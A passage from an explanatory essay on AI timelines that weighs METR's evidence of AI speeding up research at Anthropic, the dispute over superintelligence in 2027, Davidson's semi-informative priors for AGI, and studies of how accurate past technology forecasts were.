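3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the labour speed-up needed to keep going is perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12-fold in informal polls, close to Cotra's figure of 10. Cotra notes that if AI makes researchers ten times as fast and improves further as a result, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

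Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of using the new figure to predict the arrival of SAR, an AI researcher that a company would choose over the best human team.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
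| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and much of that data comes from its own staff. If Anthropic's employees overrate how much AI helps them, or if the index overstates recent progress, that one error will make several of the dates too early.

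Another problem with the last method is that it relies on a small share of the model's runs. Even in the most aggressive August version, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large, so the method discards more than 96% of them and uses the rest to predict what happens next. But if the model gave the real outcome such a low probability, it may contain an error that the remaining runs share. A search for the error was inconclusive.

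Someone who had fully believed the August model should also have doubted METR's figure. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it were not. A 4% initial chance that the speed-up is real would then rise to only 18%. The forecasters evidently had more confidence in METR, or less in their own model, than this example assumes. Either is reasonable, because the model was a rough guide and METR had seen internal data that nobody outside had. Their new forecast therefore rests mostly on their judgement of METR's evidence, and much less on a model with a record of accurate forecasts.

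### The dispute over 2027

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer on his blog. About two weeks later, he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people had changed their forecasts too quickly. He had three main objections.

**Research automation and general ability.** METR's evidence is about how fast AI is automating AI research, but TED-AI has to match top experts in virtually every intellectual field. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI research will be automated soon, but think progress in other fields will then have to wait for data that AI companies can't generate themselves. Tadepalli says METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds, but leaves open whether they are right.

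The usual reply is that a superhuman AI researcher would soon find ways around such obstacles, perhaps by inventing methods that learn from much less data. For this reason, Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly. Nobody has evidence about that step yet, because no SAR exists. The 35–65% estimate for TED-AI before 2028 depends on SAR arriving early enough in 2027 and on TED-AI following within months.

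METR's judgement tasks also cast some doubt on the first step. Designing tests of AI ability is part of AI research, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR tested public models, and Anthropic's internal models are stronger.

**Experimental computing power.** METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. By Greenblatt's estimates, if experimental computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, Anthropic's overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI, which is nearly a third of a doubling. Tadepalli thinks it would be strange if Anthropic had not sped up this growth, since a company should want to give its researchers more experiments to run as they become more productive. If so, Tadepalli calculates in a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's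 acceleration* (2026), AI's own share of the speed-up falls from 80% to below half.

AI arguably still deserves the credit, since the extra experiments were only worthwhile because AI had made the researchers faster. But a forecast depends more on whether the increase can continue. AI companies can copy software freely, but they have to buy or build computing power, so they can't keep expanding their experiments at twice the usual rate for long without taking computing power from training or from customers.

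**Inflated self-reports.** The twelvefold speed-up comes from Slack polls in which staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, wording and coarse answer options of Anthropic's more formal staff survey, and noted from its own research that people are bad at estimating such effects.

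Tadepalli tested a smaller figure, a sevenfold speed-up, by working out what a company should give up to keep it. By Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labour by 7 has the same effect as multiplying experimental computing power by $7^{0.55/0.45}$, or about 11. A company with that speed-up should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its AI, and by a similar calculation it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either.

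OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli converts both answers into a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

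This comparison isn't entirely fair to METR. OpenAI's question measures the improvement over a model that was already useful, so it leaves out any help from GPT-5.2 itself. METR's acceleration also starts in late 2025, which reduces this mismatch. The answers also come from a different company, and Anthropic may be getting more out of its AI than OpenAI does. Still, OpenAI's figure deserves more weight than the Slack polls, because people who have to name something they would give up probably think harder than people who click on an emoji.

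Tadepalli also points out that Google's new Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, though many observers had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pull away from Google DeepMind by using their better internal models. If AI assistance now determined which company led, he argues, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models, where the advantage from AI assistance would appear first.

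Naam's figures on real work support the same conclusion as the OpenAI survey. Naam does not oppose extrapolation, and he forecast the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries long before most people expected it. He had already set out his doubts about an intelligence explosion in September, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). His comparison of horizons is strong evidence that METR's chart does not describe office work, but weaker evidence about AI research at Anthropic, because his data come from OpenAI and Google.

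Sceptics still have to explain why Anthropic's index sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has become faster must believe at least one link is stronger than they thought, unless hiring or experimental computing power also grew unusually fast. Sceptics who doubt AI's contribution of labour must therefore conclude that each unit of research effort achieves more than expected, which also favours faster progress later. Tadepalli's argument about experimental computing power relies on Davidson's exception.

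Davidson now expects AI research to be automated much earlier than he did before, and he considers an intelligence explosion afterwards somewhat more likely. Because progress sped up while training computation stayed on trend, he rejects the extreme view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in computing power. The more moderate view, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, remains untested. He describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

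The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with part of the sceptics' case. He has argued for a year and a half that AI models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still expects superintelligence by 2030. His forecast is compatible with Tadepalli's, who objects to 2027 in particular.

Mowshowitz falls between the two camps. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, and that some people now wrongly treat it as the expected outcome.

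Mowshowitz also thought METR's result should have surprised fewer people. He said Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Many forecasters gave the company's own figure little weight, then moved their dates by a year or more when METR reported a similar one. Forecasters can reasonably discount a company's claims about itself somewhat, especially shortly before it goes public, as Anthropic did that autumn. But those who had given the earlier estimate even moderate weight would have needed to move their dates less in November.

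Much of the disagreement about TED-AI is over how soon it would follow SAR. Suppose a reader takes Mowshowitz's view to mean a 45% chance of SAR in 2027. If TED-AI then has an 80% chance of following before the year ends, the chance of TED-AI in 2027 is 36%, just inside the AI Futures Project's range. If the chance of it following in time is only 20%, because other fields need data that takes years to collect, the overall chance drops to 9%.

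## Starting probabilities from the history of research

People who disagree about AGI by 2027 have mostly seen the same AI systems but draw very different conclusions from them. A prior, or starting probability, leaves those systems out. Tom Davidson tried to construct one in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but not what AI systems can do. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

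### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest prior comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and assume that before 1956 every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row, averaged over all those values, is

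$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1) by the same calculation. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *k* years fail too, given that the first *n* did. The chance of success within those *k* years is whatever remains:

$$P = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+k+1} = \frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

There were 69 years without AGI from 1956 to 2024. The chance of AGI in 2025–2027 is therefore 3/73, or 4.1%, and the chance in 2025–2031 is 7/77, or 9.1%. The quoted Metaculus forecast gave 25% and 50%.

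Going from Laplace's 4.1% for 2027 (odds of 3 to 70) to Metaculus's 25% (1 to 3) takes a Bayes factor of 7.8. For 2031, going from 9.1% (1 to 10) to 50% (1 to 1) takes a factor of 10. Anyone who started from Laplace's figures and agreed with Metaculus must have seen evidence that was about eight to ten times as likely if AGI was coming by those dates as if it wasn't.

Systems such as GPT-4 could be evidence that strong, depending on how likely they were to appear even if AGI is still decades away. If they were certain to appear when AGI was near and had only a 10% chance of appearing otherwise, they supply the whole factor of 10. If they had a 50% chance of appearing otherwise, the factor is 2, and the probability of AGI by 2031 rises only to 17%. People who remember earlier breakthroughs that didn't bring AGI close tend to give estimates more like the second.

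Several weaker pieces of evidence can also be strong together, since three independent factors of 2.2 multiply to more than 10. But test scores, company revenues and researchers' enthusiasm all rise when AI models improve, so multiplying their factors together would count much of the same evidence three times.

In early 2022, the Metaculus crowd gave a 17% chance of AGI by October 2031, close to the 13% from Laplace's rule. It seems to have found most of its evidence for departing from that prior between then and spring 2023. In December 2026 its median was 15 April 2030, even further from the prior. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 4.5% chance by that date, so the crowd's 50% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 21.

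Davidson counts the gap between current systems and AGI as evidence that should move someone away from a prior. In 2021 he thought this gap made AGI within a few years less likely, and he gave scientific research as one example of work that AI could not yet match. After AI's recent results in mathematics, at least part of that evidence now makes AGI within a few years more likely.

### Replacing the 50%

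Laplace's rule gives probabilities that are clearly too high for the early years of AI research. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson's later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events for this reason.

The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI within ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* derives a correction for this. Trial length makes little difference to the quoted forecast, because after 69 years monthly trials give 4.2% and 9.2%, almost the same as yearly ones.

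Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user choose the chance of success on the first trial. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because some general knowledge about research goes into it. If the first-trial probability is 1/*m*, his standard version gives

$$P = \frac{k}{n+k+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case *m* = 2. Davidson's central choice is *m* = 300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance in the first 299.

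Another input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the yearly chance. The formula uses one virtual success, so a starting chance of 1/100 falls to 1/150 after 50 failures. With a tenth of a virtual success it would fall to 1/600, and with ten only to 1/105. Davidson considers anything from a half to one reasonable, and the choice within that range changes the result of his central yearly version by less than a percentage point.

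The first-trial probability matters far more. He estimated it from four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | The cautious figure gives 25% within 100 years, the optimistic one 50% within 50 years |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | Of ten such technologies, he expects fewer than 0.5 (stricter: 0.25) to arrive in a decade |
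| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Assumes two cases in history, and adjusts for faster progress in recent times |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | The share of open conjectures solved each year |

Davidson trusts the first class most. He lists 11 successful examples of it, with a median completion time of 75 years, and lowers his estimate because the list leaves out failures. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least like AGI. (Their rate is also based on mathematics done by people, and would be higher for 2026.) He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

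Applied to the quoted forecast, these lower starting points demand much stronger evidence than Laplace's rule does.

| First-trial probability | AGI in 2025–2027 | Bayes factor to reach 25% | AGI in 2025–2031 | Bayes factor to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.1% | 8 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 1/100 | 1.8% | 19 | 4.0% | 24 |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 41 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1/1000 | 0.3% | 119 | 0.7% | 153 |

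The formula gives little weight to the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried to build it for decades and failed. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, the 69 years of failure up to 2024 lower it only to 1/369. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2031 below 1% must have expected, before research began, that it would take many centuries.

### When to start counting, and what to count

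The choice of 1956 as the starting year makes little difference. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gets a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting the count in 2000, when a very rich buyer could first afford as much computing power as a brain has, gives 4.8%.

The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, the starting probability falls to 0.2%. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson also weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The years before 1956 then amount to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability returns to about 3%.

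Whether to define a trial as a year matters more. AI research has many more people and much bigger computers than in 1956, and counting calendar years ignores both. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI needs, and because each extra researcher tends to add less than the one before.

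To choose a first-trial probability for this version, he assumes that his yearly figure suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. AI publications had been growing at about 11%. At that rate, each year of AI research contains as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field, so the 64 years before 2020 count as 159 failed trials and the next 16 years as 40 new trials. The formula then gives 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%, double the calendar-year result.

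The third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson has to guess how this compares with research effort. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computation.

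| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are all chances of AGI by 2036. For his overall estimate, Davidson starts with 30% weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculates that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

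### The computation version in December 2026

Davidson's figures date from just after GPT-3, the 2020 language model behind his estimate of the largest training run. With his central inputs, the version that counts computation from 1956 simplifies to approximately

$$P = \frac{d}{45 + g + d}$$

Here *g* is the number of tenfold increases in the largest training run since GPT-3, and *d* is the number still to come before the deadline. About 18 of the 45 are the tenfold increases between 1956 and GPT-3, none of which produced AGI. The other 27 reflect the initial expectation that AGI would be hard. The formula reproduces his results for 2036 to within a percentage point.

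Suppose the largest training run has grown fourfold a year since GPT-3 and will keep doing so through 2031. Then *g* is about 3.9 at the end of 2026, and *d* is 0.6 for the end of 2027 and 3.0 for the end of 2031.

| Prior at the end of 2026 | AGI by end of 2027 | AGI by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Calendar years, first-trial probability 1/300 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Computation, counting from 1956 | 1.2% | 5.8% |
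| Computation, late start | 2.2% | 10% |

The last row uses another of Davidson's variants, which ignores all failures before AI developers could afford to run a brain-sized program for two weeks. He puts that at 10²¹ operations. Ignoring the early failures is reasonable if AGI needs roughly that much computing power, because researchers in 1970 could not have succeeded without it. The variant also assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as all of evolution, or about 10⁴¹ operations.

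These results depend heavily on how fast computation grows from now on, and very little on how fast it grew in the past. If training runs double in size each year, the 5.8% falls to 3.0%. Quadrupling each year until 2031 would require a run about a thousand times as large as today's, and money or electricity may run short first.

On the same assumption about growth, the version that counts from 1956 would have given about 4% for 2025–2027 and 8% for 2025–2031 in December 2024. These figures are close to Laplace's because his rule starts far too high but ignores the growth in computation, and the two errors happen to cancel. The 1956 figures require Bayes factors of 9 and 11, so a factor of about 10 is a fair estimate for someone who thinks computation drives progress, while someone who thinks only time matters needs a factor nearer 50.

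### Objections to the method

The first-trial probability is close to a guess. Davidson thinks it would be hard to go below 1/3000 or above 1/50, and across that range the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 0.5% to 12% when each calendar year counts as one trial. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, called the method "useless" and said it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, let alone give it a probability.

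Davidson concedes that the inputs are highly subjective and that reasonable people could choose values that differ from his by a factor of three or more. He argues that few people would accept the consequences of extreme values. A value of 1/3000 would give a serious scientific field only a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century. With a value of 1/20, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that AGI is impossible would have to raise it to 52% after seeing no AGI by 2020. These arguments rule out the extremes fairly well, but they leave a sixfold range.

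He also replies that the formula does not require research to be literally a series of trials. It is one way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, and he expects that other reasonable ways would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

A sceptic might object that AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, so a formula that makes the first year the most likely must be wrong. Davidson discussed this objection in his reply to two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

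He tested it with a model in which researchers must complete several independent parts to reach AGI. If the chance of AGI within the first century stays at 25%, splitting AGI into two parts raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because probability moves from the first few decades to later ones. This increase depends on not knowing how many parts are already finished. With Laplace's high starting point, the chance by 2036 is 20% if we know that one part remains, but only 0.8% if we know that three remain. A sceptic who can name three unrelated unsolved problems therefore has a strong argument, though it depends on knowledge of current AI, which the prior leaves out.

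Davidson's reviewers suggested several other reference classes. One was "crazy-hard" ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Another was the time it took to realise a technology after someone first thought of it, as from Charles Babbage's computer designs to Alan Turing, or from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. They also proposed hard business problems, the automation of jobs and the growth of the world economy. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.

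AGI belongs to all these classes, and there is no rule for deciding which one counts most. People will therefore pick the class that fits what they already think, such as alchemy if they find AGI fanciful or aircraft if they see it as ordinary engineering. Davidson combines several classes and weights them by relevance, which reduces the effect of one bad choice, but the weights still depend on judgement. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that to future research. Until someone does it, the hit rates of past predictions are the nearest substitute.

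The economist Robin Hanson, another reviewer, begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. His complaint matters for anyone who quotes the 8% alone, because that figure depends on a dozen choices that most readers will never see.

One objection is that research effort has been uneven over time. Counting researchers or computation mostly addresses this, but only if the counts are good. Davidson found estimates of the growth of AI research ranging from 3% to 21% a year. War or a ban on AI research could also change the chance of success per trial, which the formula holds constant.

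A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued more boldly that if the number of people interested in AGI's arrival grows exponentially until it happens, most of them will live shortly before it, so we probably do too. But this argument gives the same answer whenever anyone makes it. Researchers using it in the 1980s would have concluded that AGI was only about one doubling away.

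### How often technologies jump

All these priors spread the chance of AGI smoothly over time or effort. A sudden leap could bring it much sooner, so it matters how common leaps are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search through 37 technological trends for events that pushed a measure far ahead of its earlier path. Ten events clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and another five clearly produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. A further 48 appear to have produced at least ten years' worth, though the evidence is less clear.

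The researchers mostly looked at cases that someone had suggested because they seemed discontinuous, as *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out, so ten events in 37 trends does not mean that 27% of technologies jump. That post looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its guess is that about four of the 12, and probably fewer, would still seem large and clear after a closer look.

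Four in 50 is 8%, but that is the chance over a technology's whole history. If the histories average a century, the chance of a large jump is about 0.2% in any three years and 0.6% in any seven. Counting all 12 big jumps raises these to 0.7% and 1.7%. Not every jump would lead to AGI, so unexpected jumps can explain very little of a 25% chance by 2027. AI Impacts also considers the chance of any particular jump "quite low" and was not persuaded by arguments that AGI would be an exception.

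However, progress can be fast without a jump. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic put the company's capabilities index only about one year ahead of its old trend, far short of the ten years that Grace's study required for a discontinuity. On METR's time-horizon chart, ten years of progress at a doubling every four months would be 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase, so AI could become superhuman at most work without its progress ever counting as a discontinuity. The rarity of jumps is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on a single unforeseen invention before 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts like the AI Futures Project's, in which an already steep trend gets steeper.

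## How past technology predictions turned out

Nobody has tested Davidson's method on old cases, but researchers have scored old predictions whose dates have passed. They report hit rates from 3% to 100%. Much of that range comes from differences in how far ahead the predictions were made and what the researchers counted as a hit.

### Predictions for the next ten years

The quoted forecast looked three and seven years ahead, and few studies cover periods that short. Most of the evidence comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Each forecast in that study predicted the year of an event, and it succeeded if it was off by no more than 30% of the number of years it looked ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) breaks down the results by period. About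 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, with almost no difference between the first five years and the second five. Only 14% of longer forecasts succeeded.

On these figures, a prediction for 2031 is about as reliable as one for 2027, but the rule for judging them allows a larger error for the later date. An unqualified prediction in December 2024 that AGI would arrive at the end of 2027 would count as correct if AGI came within 11 months of that date. For the end of 2031, the margin would be 25 months. A forecast twenty years ahead has a margin of six years on either side, so the 14% success rate overstates how accurate such forecasts were.

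The rule also counts an event that happens much earlier than predicted as a miss, whereas AGI in 2025 would have made "AGI by 2027" true. So the 38% is not the share of events that happened by their predicted dates. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to name a year that was too early as one that was too late. If 70% of predicted events eventually happen, and half of those happen by the year named, then 35% of "by" predictions come true. If every predicted event eventually happens, the share is still only about 50%.

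Carie Mullins, one of the study's co-authors, wrote a larger report for the US Department of Defense in 2012, which New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to verify 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess by a statistically significant margin, which is a low bar. Verifying the other half of the assessable forecasts could change this result. An event that never happened leaves fewer documents behind, so the unverified forecasts may include more than their share of misses.

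Fye and colleagues examined nine traits of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference to accuracy. Experts named the most events that later happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. This is a problem for using expert surveys to date AGI, because most experts surveyed agree that AGI will probably come eventually, and the dispute over 2027 and 2031 is about timing. The advantage of quantitative methods is also limited, since Mullins could not build a model that used these traits to predict which forecasts would succeed.

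In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that later assessments found about as many true as false predictions for 2009. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The assessment of the 2019 predictions split them into 105 statements and used 34 volunteer graders, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Kurzweil may have made bolder claims about 2019, but the drop in accuracy fits what Fye and colleagues found.

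The results look better for TechCast, a project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti cite an average error of +3 or −1 years for its forecasts ten years ahead, which would fall within the margin that Fye and colleagues allowed. However, experts apparently also judged whether a technology had reached 30%, and those who hoped for it might overestimate its adoption.

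### Predictions for twenty years or more

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts passed, with an average rating of at least "Okay", according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest-rated.

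Kahn and Wiener wrote that some responsible observers thought each innovation very likely to succeed before 2000, and that they themselves agreed in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. He cites their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of up to about 83%, so their chances for the main list must have been higher. If they had given every item on the main list a 92% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50%.

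In their defence, they wrote in the same book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell how hard they were to predict. A hit rate of 45% would be impressive if most of the predictions were wild, but poor if most were safe.

Kott and Perconti found a much higher rate. They took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a novel and the findings of a US Army project. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1, with a 1 meaning that by 2020 any country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

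Part of the gap between this 76% and Fye and colleagues' 14% comes from how the two studies count technologies that arrived early. For a prediction made in 1996 for 2020, the 30% rule allows a margin of about seven years, so a weapon that was ready in 2005 would be a miss. Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit. Their rule is closer to what "AGI by 2027" means.

Kott and Perconti's scoring was unusual in other ways. They published in 2018, so the scientists graded the forecasts two years before the deadline. When a source said a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti dropped the condition and scored the forecast as a plain claim that the technology would be available.

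Some of the statements also contradict each other. One is that ground and air platforms will not have laser weapons, and another is that a combat aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. Two others conflict in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At least one statement in each pair was very likely to come true whatever happened, so one coming true is not evidence of foresight.

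Kott and Perconti also describe a 30-year check on the Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. Someone flipping coins would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some skill, but 18 predictions is a small sample. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the participants in a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that the forecast had been too optimistic and that many participants had become disillusioned with the project.

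The largest collection of very long-range predictions comes from three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, commissioned the research group Arb to score them. He wanted people famous for something other than being right about the future, so Arb used only their non-fiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) sums up the result as not great but not terrible.

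Karnofsky's tables cover predictions at least 30 years ahead. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were together right 171 times and wrong 218 times, a hit rate of 44%. Counting another 69 ambiguous predictions as misses lowers the rate to 37%. Arb also rated how far each prediction went beyond what people already believed. Among those that went furthest, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 cases, Clarke in 14 of 24 and Heinlein in 1 of 17, so Asimov's and Clarke's success did not depend on stating the obvious. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb filled in each author's average period, so the exercise tests whether things happened but hardly tests the timing.

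An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), reached a similar figure. It compared predictions Americans made in that period with what followed, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
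|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Albright | 33 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health Delphi | 30 | Panel right about whether it would happen | 72% |
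| Leech | 30 or more | Correct, with ambiguous cases left out | 44% |
| Wise | Various | Fulfilled or in the process of fulfilment | Under 50% |

### How much depends on the grader

Graders have differed widely on Kurzweil's record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. The blogger Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Kurzweil's own figure, as quoted by the futurist Andy Hines, was 78% exactly right and 3% wrong. Hines says he and his colleagues graded their own predictions as about 67% accurate, but Albright's panel later made him less confident in such numbers.

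Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people whose record he already knew. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of the predictions he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and Patrick Dixon 10%. None of the futurists did well, so Luu added some people from memory who he thought had good records. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50% right and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu admits that choosing them this way may bias the comparison, so the difference between the two groups is weaker evidence than the futurists' low scores.

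Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject without knowing much about it or examining their past mistakes. Yegge had worked at Amazon and Google, knew the field in depth and heard a lot about what was coming. If Luu is right, that counts in favour of people inside AI companies, at least on subjects they work on directly.

Caplan's 100% record came mostly from betting against bold claims. However, Wise found that predictions of a continuing status quo were no more accurate than predictions of change, so Caplan's record may not justify always betting on no change. His choice of which claims to bet against may have mattered more than the direction of his bets.

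Karnofsky, defending futurists, accepts that many were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. The distinction is fair, and it limits how far past hit rates can be used to judge a forecast like Metaculus'. Kahn and Wiener were badly calibrated because they implied that their predictions had a 90–95% chance of coming true, and 45% did. If they had given each prediction a 45% chance, they would have been perfectly calibrated with the same number of hits. Most of the old predictions have no probability attached, so they can't show how often events given a 25% chance come true.

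The studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, so they cannot show how often developments as large as AGI took everyone by surprise. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the more profound weakness of their own work, because they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never arrives.

### Computing and other steady trends

Predictions about computers have been more accurate than those about other technologies. Albright's panel accepted about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication, and fewer than half of those in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's data, forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87 on average, while those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that predictions about computers and robots were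 more accurate, but could not explain why.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing power had been getting steadily better and cheaper for some time, so a forecaster could extend the trend. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who had extended the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicine and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics.

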